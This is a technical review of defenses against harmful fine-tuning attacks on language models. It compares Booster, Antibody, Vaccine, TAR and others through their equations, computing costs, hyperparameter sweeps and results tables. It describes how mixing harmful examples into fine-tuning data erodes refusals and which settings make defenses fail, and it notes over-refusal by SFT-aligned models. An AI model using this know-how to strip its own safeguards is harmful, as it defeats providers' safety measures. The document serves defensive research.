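$$\delta = \nabla f+\lambda_t\nabla S, \qquad \lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{a_t-\nabla S\cdot\nabla f}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}\right\}$$

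Under the same first-order approximation that Booster uses, ∇S = ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′). Replacing λ_t with a constant λ turns the update into

$$\nabla f(w)+\lambda\left[\nabla h(w)-\nabla h(w')\right]$$

which is exactly Booster's.

The required reduction is set to a_t = 5‖∇S‖², so the weight becomes

$$\lambda_t=\max\left\{0,\ 5-\frac{\nabla S\cdot\nabla f}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}\right\}$$

When the alignment gradient has no effect on sharpness, λ_t is 5, the same as Booster's default. It rises above 5 when safety training would increase sharpness and falls below 5 when safety training would reduce it. Whenever λ_t is above zero, substituting it into the update gives

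$$\delta=\nabla f_{\perp}+5\nabla S$$

where ∇f_⊥ is the part of the alignment gradient perpendicular to ∇S. The adaptive weight therefore removes the part of the alignment gradient that affects sharpness and puts a fixed multiple of ∇S in its place.

In the earlier one-weight example, ∇S was −0.1 and the alignment gradient was 1. Booster's constant weight of 5 on ∇S gave a combined gradient of 0.5, so the model moved slightly away from compliance. The adaptive weight is 5 + 0.1/0.01 = 15, which gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and moves the model toward compliance. With only one model weight, there is no perpendicular direction, so the alignment gradient disappears. A large model has many other directions in which it can learn to refuse, but the example shows that guaranteeing a reduction in sharpness can weaken alignment.

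The guarantee holds only for small, plain gradient steps with an exact ∇S. The experiments use AdamW and an approximate ∇S, so sharpness could still rise on some steps.

### Refusals at the moved weights

Booster penalizes a fall in harmful loss, but it doesn't check whether the moved model still refuses. Antibody adds a refusal loss, r(w′), to do this. It is the cross-entropy loss on generic refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", when the model with the moved weights receives a harmful request. The full alignment objective is

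$$f(w)+\lambda_t S(w)+0.05\,r(w')$$

Like Antibody, CTRAP trains the model to give a fixed kind of answer after a simulated harmful step, but it does so for ordinary requests, to make the model useless after such a step. The refusal version of TAR is closer to Antibody in purpose. It compares a refusal with a harmful answer after many simulated steps, while Antibody only makes refusals more likely after one.

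The refusal loss also supports Antibody's second defense, which works during fine-tuning. For each example in a customer's batch, the software compares the probability of the uploaded answer y_i with that of a generic refusal y_r. It then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one:

$$s_i=\log\frac{\pi_w(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_w(y_r\mid x_i)}, \qquad v_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

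The constant τ controls how strongly the weights depend on the scores and is 1 by default. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −3, the first would get 99.3% of the weight and the second 0.7%. An aligned model should find a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples should get low scores and contribute little to the update.

This protection weakens if the model starts to forget its refusals. Harmful answers then get higher scores and larger weights, which speeds up the forgetting. The refusal loss is meant to stop this cycle from starting by keeping refusals likely after a simulated harmful step.

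Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on 100 harmful examples from a different source than the alignment data. These still scored lower than benign examples, and the gap widened during fine-tuning. The scores are less likely to catch harmless-looking examples that train a model to obey every instruction, because they contain no requests that an aligned model should refuse. As written, the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer, so long benign answers could get less weight than short ones unless the software corrects for length.

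### What each part of Antibody contributes

Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested Llama-2-7B on GSM8K with p = 0.2.

| Method | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.94 | 10.90% |
| Sharpness penalty with adaptive weight | 13.02 | 16.00% |
| The same, plus sample weighting | 4.44 | 13.83% |
| The same, plus refusal loss (full Antibody) | 1.24 | 15.07% |
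| Booster | 9.06 | 16.27% |

With the adaptive penalty alone, Antibody's harmful score was about four points higher than Booster's. Antibody beat Booster only with sample weighting, which requires control of the fine-tuning stage.

Another experiment in the same paper seems to contradict this. Nguyen and colleagues gave Booster the adaptive weight and report that its harmful score fell consistently, for example from 15.88 to 8.97 on AGNEWS. According to their theorem, Booster with an adaptive weight is the same method as the sharpness penalty in the second row of the table. The paper does not explain why the adaptive weight seems to help Booster in this experiment but hurt it in the other.

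Using a constant weight instead of the adaptive one makes little difference in the full method. It raised the harmful score from 1.24 to 2.15 on GSM8K, and by less than half a point on SST-2 and AGNEWS. Booster also nearly matched Antibody's harmful score on GSM8K when combined with Lisa, which adds a defense during fine-tuning. The combination scored 1.29, although its accuracy was lower, at 12.23%. Antibody's large lead over Booster in the table is therefore better evidence for defending both stages than for the adaptive penalty.

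### Comparing the objectives

| Method | Simulated attack | Added to the main loss | Intended result of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | One step of length α | λ[h(w) − h(w′)] | Harmful loss falls slowly |
| TAR, for knowledge | 64 steps | −λE(w′), averaged along the path | Predictions on restricted text stay close to random |
| TAR, for refusals | 64 steps | λ × DPO loss at w′, averaged along the path | Model still prefers refusals |
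| CTRAP | One step, −α∇h(w) | λc(w′) | Model repeats one token |
| SEAM | None; compares gradient directions | β cos(∇h, ∇b), plus a reward for high harmful loss | Benign loss rises |
| Antibody, alignment stage | One step of length 0.1 | λ_t[h(w) − h(w′)] + 0.05r(w′) | Harmful loss falls slowly and refusals stay likely |

Some of these terms would conflict. Booster reduces the effect of a harmful step, while CTRAP is meant to make that step break the model. CTRAP's simulated step is proportional to the harmful gradient, so if Booster made the gradient ten times smaller, the step would be ten times shorter, and the model would have to go from working normally to collapsing over that shorter distance.

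Booster's penalty and Antibody's refusal loss are easier to combine, because both train the model to resist the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested this combination on GSM8K with p = 0.2 and no defense during fine-tuning.

| User examples, n | Harmful score, Booster | Harmful score, Booster with refusal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 9.06 | 5.34 |
| 1,500 | 31.76 | 28.90 |
| 2,000 | 39.49 | 41.82 |
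| 2,500 | 44.49 | 48.45 |

Booster with the refusal loss did better than Booster alone at 1,000 and 1,500 examples but slightly worse at 2,000 and 2,500. Since the number of epochs was fixed, larger datasets also meant more training steps. Training the model to refuse after a single short step may protect it only near its starting weights, and a longer attack moves it well beyond them. TAR's longer simulations kept the harmful loss high for longer, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the refusal loss with a simulated attack of more than one step.

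## Computing cost, data needs and tuning

Simulating an attack during alignment takes extra computation, and longer simulations take more. TAR runs 64 training steps on harmful data before each update. Booster computes three gradients per step, while ordinary SFT computes one, and each gradient needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. Over the standard 10,000 alignment steps, Booster needs 30,000 forward and backward passes instead of 10,000.

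### Time and memory

Huang and colleagues measured alignment time and peak GPU memory use. Nguyen and colleagues later repeated the measurements for most of the same methods on the same model, Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Hours (Huang) | Memory (Huang) | Hours (Nguyen) | Memory (Nguyen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.54 | 49.33 GB | 1.00 | 53.68 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.06 | 50.52 GB | 1.98 | 54.70 GB |
| Booster | 1.86 | 57.86 GB | 5.09 | 64.36 GB |
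| RepNoise | 2.69 | 72.47 GB | – | – |
| Antibody | – | – | 5.81 | 64.55 GB |

Booster took 3.4 times as long as SFT in the original measurements, slightly more than the number of passes predicts, and 5.1 times as long in the later measurements by Nguyen and colleagues. The total number of examples processed was almost the same, since Nguyen and colleagues used 4,972 examples instead of 5,000, again for 20 epochs. Their larger batches of 16 reduced only the number of steps, to about 6,200.

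Slower hardware probably explains why every method took longer. Nguyen and colleagues used an A100 graphics processor, while *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the newer, faster H100 as the source of the original Booster figures. But the change in processor should affect SFT and Booster by about the same factor. Vaccine, which makes two passes on safe answers, took almost exactly twice as long as SFT in both papers, so Booster's higher ratio probably comes from something Vaccine doesn't do, such as processing harmful answers.

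Harmful answers may take longer to process than refusals because they are longer. If a pass on a harmful batch takes k times as long as a pass on a safe one, Booster should take 1 + 2k times as long as SFT. By this formula, k is about 1.2 in the original measurements and about 2.0 in the later ones. Both teams drew their harmful answers from BeaverTails, so the answers were probably of similar length. But longer answers could add much more time on a slower processor with larger batches than on a fast one with small batches, which may have capacity to spare.

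This explanation is a guess, since neither paper times the individual passes, and differences between the two teams' code could also have changed the ratio. Antibody's running time slightly supports it. Antibody's alignment adds a loss on short, generic refusals to Booster's three gradients and took 0.72 hours longer than Booster. That is less than the hour SFT needed for one pass per step on complete safe answers.

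Longer harmful answers could also explain most of the extra memory. Booster used 8.53 GB more than SFT, whereas Vaccine, which processes no harmful answers, used only 1.19 GB more. Huang and colleagues attribute Booster's increase to storing three gradients and a batch of harmful data, but with LoRA these are too small to account for it. If the adapter has about 16.8 million trainable weights, as estimated earlier, three gradients at four bytes per number take only about 0.2 GB, and the text of a batch takes even less. A more likely cause is the activations that the software keeps from the forward pass for the backward pass, because these grow with the length of the text.

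Storing gradients would take much more memory if a provider aligned the model by updating every weight instead of using LoRA. A gradient for seven billion weights takes about 14 GB even at two bytes per number, so keeping two extra gradients would add about 28 GB. The extra memory measured with LoRA therefore doesn't show how much Booster would need in full-parameter alignment.

### Spreading the cost over many customers

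Booster adds no time to the customer's fine-tuning job, which took 0.10 hours (six minutes) with or without it in Huang and colleagues' measurements. It does lengthen the provider's alignment stage, from 0.54 to 1.86 hours, but the provider runs that stage only once per model. If N customers then fine-tune the model, the extra 1.32 hours averages out to 1.32/N hours per job, or about 4,750/N seconds.

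| Fine-tuning jobs, N | Extra alignment time per job |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79 minutes |
| 100 | 48 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.8 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 seconds |

Spread over 1,000 customers, the extra time is about 1.3% of a six-minute job. Commercial safety training takes far longer than half an hour, but the same arithmetic applies. If SFT took 10,000 processor-hours and Booster took 3.4 times as many, the extra 24,000 hours spread over a million jobs would come to about 86 seconds each. A provider that releases a new model every few months has to repeat the extra computation each time, and a developer aligning a model for a single customer cannot spread it over other customers.

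A defense applied during fine-tuning may add little time to each job, but the total grows with every job. In Nguyen and colleagues' measurements, Antibody's weighting of customer examples added 0.20 hours per job, while Booster added 4.09 hours to alignment. By the 21st job, the weighting would have added more time in total than Booster.

Other fine-tuning defenses take less computing time. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* introduces a method that learns a weight for each customer example during fine-tuning. The method added about half a minute to two minutes per job, depending on whether one uses the reported time per epoch or the reported total. Ignoring the difference in hardware, the added time would reach Booster's 1.32 hours after roughly 45 to 130 jobs.

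The same paper describes its method as more than three times as fast as Booster, which is misleading for a fine-tuning service. The 1.95 hours it lists for Booster equals Huang and colleagues' total for one alignment run and one fine-tuning job, and a provider would not repeat the alignment for every customer. The paper also points out that Booster does not fit on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, but neither did ordinary SFT alignment in Huang and colleagues' setup.

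The argument about computing overhead applies less clearly to Lisa, which alternates between customer data and alignment data. Lisa added no measurable time to fine-tuning in either paper, though it used about 5 GB more memory than SFT in one and 14 GB more in the other. If it keeps the total number of steps the same, it uses some of them on alignment data instead of the customer's task, so its main drawback would be lower accuracy on that task.

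### How strong to make the penalty

The provider needs more computing time than one alignment run takes, because it also has to choose λ and α. Testing one pair of values means aligning a model and then attacking it, which takes 1.96 hours at Huang and colleagues' speeds. Testing twenty pairs would take about 39 hours, even with only one attack on each model.

Huang and colleagues varied λ with α fixed at 0.1, then attacked each model with the default mixture of SST-2 and 10% harmful examples.

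| λ | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.00 | 92.66% |
| 0.1 | 25.60 | 93.35% |
| 1 | 26.00 | 91.40% |
| 5 | 8.30 | 93.23% |
| 10 | 6.00 | 93.58% |
| 20 | 5.20 | 93.46% |
| 50 | 23.40 | 93.58% |
| 100 | 77.20 | 93.58% |

The penalty had almost no effect up to λ = 1, worked well between 5 and 20, and lost most of its benefit at 50. At 100, the model was far more harmful after the attack than one with no defense. Huang and colleagues suggest that a penalty this strong prevents the model from learning the safe answers properly. This fits the earlier analysis of the update, in which the penalty tends to lower the harmful loss while the alignment loss raises it. With a large enough λ, the penalty should outweigh the alignment loss and make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

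Fine-tuning accuracy stayed at 93.58% for λ = 10, 50 and 100, so a provider could not detect the failure from accuracy and would have to test the model's safety directly. Huang and colleagues give only the scores after the attack, so it is unclear whether the model never learned to refuse or learned but forgot quickly. Testing the aligned model before fine-tuning would show which happened.

These results strengthen the suspicion that the Booster component had very little effect in the VaccineBooster study. Every λ that Akram and colleagues tried lies in the range where Huang and colleagues found almost no benefit, although the thresholds may not carry over exactly to VaccineBooster's different training setup.

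### How long to make the simulated step

The results for α, with λ fixed at 5, changed even more abruptly.

| α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 31.80 | 4.70 | 8.30 | 72.40 | 78.00 | 75.30 |
| Fine-tuning accuracy (%) | 93.35 | 92.78 | 93.23 | 92.66 | 89.11 | 91.97 |

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the failure at large α: training can become unstable, and too long a step no longer resembles a real harmful step. Li and colleagues also warn that a poorly chosen step size can make the defense fail or destabilize training. TAR benefited from simulating 64 steps, so a long simulated attack is not necessarily a problem. But TAR recomputes the gradient after every step, while Booster takes a single step using the gradient at its starting point. The longer that step, the less informative the gradient is about the point where the step ends.

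The approximation for a short step also suggests why the result could be worse than no defense. The drop in harmful loss becomes negative when

$$\lVert g\rVert < \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\,u^{\top}Hu$$

where uᵀHu is the curvature along the harmful gradient g. This is the overshoot described earlier. Once it occurs, the optimizer can reduce the penalty further by making the curvature stronger, which favors weights near the bottom of a narrow valley where harmful answers are likely. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the threshold five times higher, so training would reach it much sooner. Huang and colleagues did not record the drop during these runs, so nobody has confirmed that this is what happened.

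The two sets of results don't fit the short-step approximation perfectly. For a short step, the penalty is roughly λα times the length of the harmful gradient, so a model trained with λ = 5 and α = 0.01 should have a weaker penalty than one trained with λ = 1 and α = 0.1. Their harmful scores were 4.70 and 26.00, the reverse of what this predicts. Perhaps a step of 0.1 is too long for the approximation. If the harmful loss falls steeply and then levels off within a distance of about 0.01, a step of 0.1 would hardly increase the drop, and the penalty for a given λ would be about the same at both lengths. Measuring the drop at several step lengths from the same weights would test this.

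Small differences in these tables mean little. Booster is the same as SFT when λ = 0 or α = 0, yet those two runs scored 27.00 and 31.80, and the SFT baseline in the main experiment scored 33.70. The sampling error for each score is only about 1.5 points, so much of this spread probably comes from randomness in training. The default version of Booster scored 8.30 in these tests and 4.00 in another test with what appear to be the same settings. The results do show that λ = 100 and α = 0.5 are dangerous, but not that λ = 20 is better than λ = 5 or that α = 0.01 is better than α = 0.1.

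### One setting for every customer

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best λ and α depend on the customer's task, which the provider doesn't know during alignment. They say it is challenging to find one suitable pair of values, and that the pair may not be the best for any particular task. They kept both values fixed in their own comparison across tasks, which is fairer than tuning Booster separately for each task.

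A provider could choose by running test attacks on several tasks and keeping the pair with the best worst-case result. This would add little computing time per setting, because each attack takes six minutes and the same aligned model can be reused for all of them. But it protects only against attacks similar to the ones tested. Since values that were too high did more damage than values that were too low, the middle of the working range is safer than a value near its upper end, even if the higher value scores slightly better in testing.

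A value of α that works for one model may not suit another, because α is a distance across all the trainable weights. A step of length α changes a typical weight by α/√d, where d is the number of trainable weights. Going from 16.8 million LoRA weights to seven billion weights would make this change about 20 times smaller at the same α, so α would have to rise from 0.1 to about 2 to keep the change the same. It is unclear whether that would be the right choice.

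Antibody's weight is adaptive, but someone still has to tune the length of the simulated step and the constant that sets the required reduction in sharpness.

### How many harmful examples the defender needs

Booster can work with very few harmful examples. Huang and colleagues kept the alignment dataset at 5,000 examples and varied only the size of the harmful dataset.

| Harmful examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
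|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 65.90 | 61.00 | 54.00 | 5.10 | 2.30 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

Fifty harmful examples were enough for Booster, and adding more brought no clear benefit. The provider therefore has less data to collect, but alignment is no faster, because Booster still computes two gradients on harmful data at every step.

With 20 examples or fewer, the defense left models much more vulnerable than SFT did, with scores between 54 and 66 compared with around 30 for SFT. Huang and colleagues explain that such a small set cannot represent the harmful step accurately. That would explain why the penalty didn't help, but probably not why the models did worse than SFT.

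Memorization could explain the extra damage. With five harmful examples and a batch size of 10, every simulated step could use all five, so each could be used up to 10,000 times. If the model memorizes those answers, the penalty falls to almost nothing, because another step can't make them much more likely. Alignment would then include a small harmful fine-tuning attack, and Qi and colleagues showed that ten examples can be enough for such an attack. With 5,000 harmful examples, each is used only about 20 times, and memorizing them all is harder. Recording the harmful loss on the defender's own examples during alignment would show whether the model memorizes them.

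Fifty examples are also unlikely to be enough against every attack. BeaverTails covers 14 categories of harm, so the defender's 50 examples averaged fewer than four per category. That was enough to represent an attack drawn from the same distribution, but the defender might need a larger or more varied set if the attacker used a different kind of harmful data.

### Why the alignment dataset matters more

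Nguyen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about data. They shrank the alignment and harmful datasets together and attacked the resulting models on three tasks, with 20% harmful data.

| Examples in each dataset | SST-2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | Average harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.05 | 40.49 | 43.49 | 39.34 |
| 2,500 | 22.46 | 21.32 | 31.19 | 24.99 |
| 4,972 | 14.31 | 15.88 | 9.06 | 13.08 |

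With 1,000 examples in each dataset, Booster's average harmful score was three times as high as with the full datasets. It was also higher than the 31.60 that SFT averaged on the same tasks with the full alignment dataset. Average fine-tuning accuracy was 65.19% at both the smallest and the largest size, so accuracy on the customer's task again did not reveal the increase in harmfulness.

The two findings are compatible, because Huang and colleagues reduced only the harmful dataset. A thousand harmful examples is 20 times the number that worked in their test, so a shortage of harmful data is unlikely to explain the poor results. The smaller alignment dataset is a better explanation, since Huang and colleagues also found much weaker protection with 500 alignment examples (described earlier with the combination of Vaccine and Booster).

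This difference makes sense given what each dataset does. The harmful examples are needed only to estimate roughly the average direction in which an attack would push the weights, and a modest sample is enough for that. The alignment dataset has to teach the model to refuse every kind of request the provider cares about, because the penalty cannot teach refusal. If the model has learned to refuse only a narrow set of requests, the penalty can slow the loss of those refusals but doesn't help with the rest.

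The amount of training may also have affected the results. If Nguyen and colleagues kept the usual 20 epochs, cutting the dataset from 4,972 to 1,000 examples also cut the number of alignment steps from about 6,200 to about 1,250. The model would then have had less time to learn refusals and to train under the penalty. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their test because they left the alignment dataset unchanged, which kept the number of steps at 10,000. Training on 1,000 alignment examples for five times as many epochs would separate the effect of less data from the effect of less training.

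Other alignment-stage defenses also benefit from more alignment data, and choosing the examples well can reduce how many they need. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, found that T-Vaccine's harmful score fell from 64.30 with 1,000 alignment examples to 51.30 with 5,000. They trained a selector to rank examples by how much they help a model withstand an attack. The selector gives each example a weight. To set the weights, they took one training step on the weighted examples and then one simulated harmful step, and adjusted the weights to lower the model's resulting loss on separate safe answers.

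Aligning on the highest-ranked examples instead of the full dataset cut training time by about 57% for both RepNoise and T-Vaccine, and lowered their harmful scores by about three points. However, the provider must first train the selector, which requires harmful data. If Booster's alignment time fell by the same proportion, it would drop by more than half but still be longer than that of SFT on the full dataset.

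## Results under the standard attack and in later re-tests

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues tested Booster's default settings on four user tasks and three models. They used p = 0.1 throughout and n = 1,000 for every task except AlpacaEval. Booster cut the harmful score by more than half on three of the four tasks and barely changed it on the fourth.

### Results by task

These are the harmful scores on Llama-2-7B. Lisa works during fine-tuning, while RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster work during alignment.

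| Task | SFT | Lisa | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.70 | 23.70 | 32.10 | 28.30 | 8.30 |
| AGNEWS | 30.70 | 16.80 | 27.30 | 25.20 | 7.10 |
| GSM8K | 14.80 | 5.10 | 16.60 | 3.70 | 6.40 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.70 | 14.30 | 36.50 | 43.40 | 36.70 |
| Average | 29.98 | 14.98 | 28.13 | 25.15 | 14.63 |

The GSM8K row is unreliable because its SFT and RepNoise entries match, in both harmful score and accuracy, the results Huang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper for a weaker attack with p = 0.05. Their separate GSM8K experiments at p = 0.1 give harmful scores of 23.20 for SFT, 23.80 for RepNoise, 10.50 for Vaccine, 10.00 for Lisa and 9.50 for Booster. By those figures, Booster lowers the score by 13.7 points instead of 8.4 and is about level with Vaccine instead of slightly behind.

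The paper's text also overstates Booster's average lead across the four tasks. It reports leads of 19.68 points over RepNoise and 16.7 over Vaccine, but the scores in the table give 13.5 and 10.5.

On AlpacaEval, Booster's score was only four points below SFT's. Sampling error alone makes that gap uncertain by about two points, and undefended models in the same paper varied by several points between runs, so the true benefit could be zero.

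### Why open-ended instructions may weaken the defense

The longer AlpacaEval attack may be part of the explanation. It ran for 7,000 steps (100 epochs on 700 examples), and the model trained on harmful examples 7,000 times in total. On the other tasks, both figures were 2,000. Booster also weakens on SST-2 when the attack gets longer.

But if the extra steps had made the attack much stronger, the undefended model (SFT) should also have done much worse. It scored 40.70 after 7,000 steps on AlpacaEval, not far above the 33.70 it scored after 2,000 steps on SST-2. Something about the AlpacaEval data seems to remove Booster's advantage in particular.

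One possible explanation is the wording of the requests. AlpacaEval contains everyday questions, such as why cats rub against people's legs, and the training answers, written by GPT-4, respond to them directly. Many harmful requests in BeaverTails are also short, conversational questions. Training a model to answer everyday questions may make it more likely to answer harmful ones, much as the harmless Alpaca and Dolly datasets weakened refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. Sentiment labels and arithmetic problems look much less like harmful requests, which would explain why Booster remains effective on SST-2 and GSM8K.

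Booster's penalty would do little to stop this, because benign training could make the model more likely to open its answers directly while hardly changing the average loss over whole harmful answers.

Fine-tuning a Booster model on AlpacaEval with no harmful examples would help to separate these explanations, as would repeating the original attack with 2,000 steps. Huang and colleagues report neither experiment. Until someone runs them, the result is a warning for providers whose customers train general assistants, since those customers' data looks more like AlpacaEval than SST-2.

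### Results by model

Huang and colleagues repeated the SST-2 attack on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B.

| Model | SFT | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.70 | 32.10 | 28.30 | 8.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.30 | 63.60 | 45.00 | 11.20 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.50 | 33.90 | 16.80 | 1.60 |

Booster had the lowest score on all three models, by margins far larger than sampling error. It also did well with GSM8K, scoring 2.30 on Gemma-2-9B and 4.90 on Qwen2-7B, compared with 26.40 and 37.90 for SFT. Booster scored worst on Gemma-2-9B with SST-2 but best on it with GSM8K, so these results don't show that one model is easier to protect than another.

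The comparison with RepNoise is less convincing than the one with Vaccine. Huang and colleagues tried five strengths for Vaccine and chose the best, but describe no such search for RepNoise. RepNoise barely improved on SFT in most of their tests but did much better in its own developers' experiments, so different settings might have narrowed the gap.

### Accuracy on the user's task

Booster did not noticeably reduce performance on the user's task. At p = 0.1 on Llama-2-7B, its fine-tuning accuracy was 93.23% on SST-2, compared with 93.12% for SFT, and 87.20% on AGNEWS, compared with 85.90%. On GSM8K it was 18.10%, compared with 16.10%. Its AlpacaEval score was slightly lower than SFT's, at 45.19% compared with 45.67%, a difference of less than one answer out of 122.

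On Qwen2-7B, Booster had higher accuracy than SFT on both SST-2 and GSM8K. On Gemma-2-9B, its accuracy was about one point lower on both. Most of these gaps are close to sampling error, so they are better evidence that Booster preserves accuracy than that it improves it.

The exception is fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, where Booster reached 92.89% and SFT 81.54%. Huang and colleagues conjecture that ordinary safety training overfits, leaving a model that refuses even harmless requests, and that the penalty prevents this by adding a second objective to the alignment loss. Fine-tuning on a user dataset that is small or has no harmful examples may not be enough to undo these refusals. Booster also led on a small dataset of 500 examples, 10% of them harmful, with 92.66% against 85.44%.

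Another result from the same experiments supports the idea that SFT models refuse too much. Replacing 50 of the 1,000 SST-2 examples with harmful ones raised the SFT model's accuracy to 91.74%, even though this left fewer examples of sentiment classification. The harmful examples contain no information about sentiment, but they show compliance with harmful requests, so training on them could make a model stop refusing.

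Overfitting in the usual sense is a less natural description, because Booster fitted the alignment data almost as closely as SFT did. The two aligned models differed more in their harmful loss, which stayed low under Booster and more than doubled under SFT. SFT may have made compliant answers less likely in general, including harmless ones, while Booster largely avoided this. A simple check would be to count how many of the wrong answers on SST-2 were refusals.

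Before any fine-tuning, Gemma-2-9B did almost as well on GSM8K when aligned with Booster as with SFT, but worse with Vaccine. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, Vaccine still scored lower, at 52.5%, compared with 59.5% for SFT and 58.4% for Booster. However, one mathematics test is a narrow measure of general ability, and because Huang and colleagues give no score for the model before alignment, the results don't show how much ability the safety training itself removed.

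In the same test, the harmful scores before fine-tuning were 1.5 for SFT, 0.9 for RepNoise, 0.7 for Booster and 0.6 for Vaccine. All four models refused almost every harmful request at the start, so the large differences after the attack reflect how well they kept refusing.

### Overlapping datasets

Overlap between datasets casts some doubt on these scores. Many studies in this field take their alignment and attack examples from the same filtered version of BeaverTails, prepared by Rosati and colleagues, and their test questions from another part of BeaverTails. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), for instance, takes both the safe examples for its defense and the harmful examples for its attack from this collection. Nguyen and colleagues found that the commonly used alignment, attack and evaluation sets overlap, and they credit Qi, Wei and colleagues with pointing out the problem in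 *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

Huang and colleagues state that the defender and the attacker used different harmful examples. The two sets could still share questions, paired with different answers. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how large the overlap is.

Its effect on the results depends on which sets share questions:

- If alignment questions reappear in the test, aligned models look safer than they are, because they have practiced refusing those questions.
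- If attack questions reappear in the test, models look more harmful, because they have practiced answering them.
- If the defender's harmful questions reappear in the attack, Booster's simulated step becomes unusually accurate. SFT and Vaccine gain nothing from this, since neither trains on harmful answers.

Only the last kind of overlap would clearly exaggerate Booster's advantage over SFT. The others distort both methods' scores, though not necessarily equally.

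### The re-test on separate data

Nguyen and colleagues built three datasets with no overlap. They aligned models on 4,972 examples from the usual collection and took the attacker's harmful examples from a pool of 4,986 that Qi, Wei and colleagues had selected from a larger release of BeaverTails. They tested the models on 699 questions from a separate evaluation set. They averaged each result over three runs, except on AlpacaEval, which they ran once.

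Most of their tests used p = 0.2, twice the standard harmful fraction. The last column gives the percentage by which Booster lowered SFT's harmful score.

| Model | Task | SFT | Vaccine | Booster | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 36.29 | 44.16 | 14.31 | 61% |
| Llama-2-7B | AGNEWS | 34.57 | 39.73 | 15.88 | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 23.94 | 23.60 | 9.06 | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlpacaEval | 39.48 | 55.94 | 36.91 | 7% |
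| Qwen2-7B | SST-2 | 33.86 | 29.80 | 3.96 | 88% |
| Qwen2-7B | AGNEWS | 31.00 | 28.66 | 3.48 | 89% |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 14.54 | 18.17 | 2.19 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SST-2 | 40.77 | 51.65 | 28.47 | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AGNEWS | 39.91 | 51.64 | 19.22 | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 32.05 | 38.24 | 22.13 | 31% |

Overlap does not seem to explain Booster's advantage on Llama-2-7B. In the original experiments at p = 0.2, Booster's score was 59% lower than SFT's on SST-2 and 57% lower on GSM8K, close to the 61% and 62% reductions in the re-test. At the standard p = 0.1, Nguyen and colleagues found scores of 2.91 for Booster and 15.59 for SFT on GSM8K, which is a larger proportional reduction than in the original paper.

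The absolute scores are not comparable between the two papers. Both SFT and Booster scored lower in the re-test at the same p, possibly because Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 16 instead of 10 on this model, which shortened the attack from 2,000 steps to 1,250. They also used different attack data and test questions.

Booster was weak on AlpacaEval again. It scored 36.91, almost the same as the original 36.70, although the harmful fraction had doubled. This suggests that the amount of harmful data is not the main cause of the weakness. Lisa scored 11.44 and Antibody 24.18. Both continue to protect the model during fine-tuning, which seems to matter more when the user's data consists of open-ended instructions.

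The re-test differs most from the original on Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues found reductions of 83% on SST-2 and 91% on GSM8K at p = 0.1, while the reductions in the re-test were only about 30% on each at p = 0.2. Batch size cannot be the reason, because Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 10 for this model. The higher harmful fraction probably explains some of the difference, and separating the datasets may explain some too, but the two effects can't be distinguished without a run at p = 0.1 on the new data. Booster also protected Gemma-2-9B less well than Llama-2-7B in the CTRAP experiments.

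Vaccine did worse than SFT in seven of the ten tests. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Nguyen and colleagues followed Vaccine's own procedure of merging the alignment adapter into the model and training a new adapter during the attack. They don't describe doing this for SFT or Booster.

The re-test also confirmed that Booster preserves accuracy. On GSM8K, Booster reached 68.63% on Qwen2-7B and 58.97% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 64.66% and 56.73% for SFT. Across the four Llama-2-7B tasks, it averaged 65.20%, the highest of the five methods tested.

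### A less favorable test on newer models

Results were much worse in a comparison from September 2026. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proposes a defense that adjusts each fine-tuning update. It aims to let no more than a chosen fraction of safe answers become much less likely than they were before fine-tuning. The paper compares this defense with earlier ones, including Booster, on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

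The harmful scores below are percentages. The third column shows the SFT-aligned model before the attack, and the rest show models after it.

| Model | p | SFT before attack | SST-2: SFT | SST-2: Booster | AGNEWS: SFT | AGNEWS: Booster | GSM8K: SFT | GSM8K: Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.1 | 35.0 | 43.7 | 49.3 | 44.5 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.5 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 54.5 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 71.5 |
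| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.5 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
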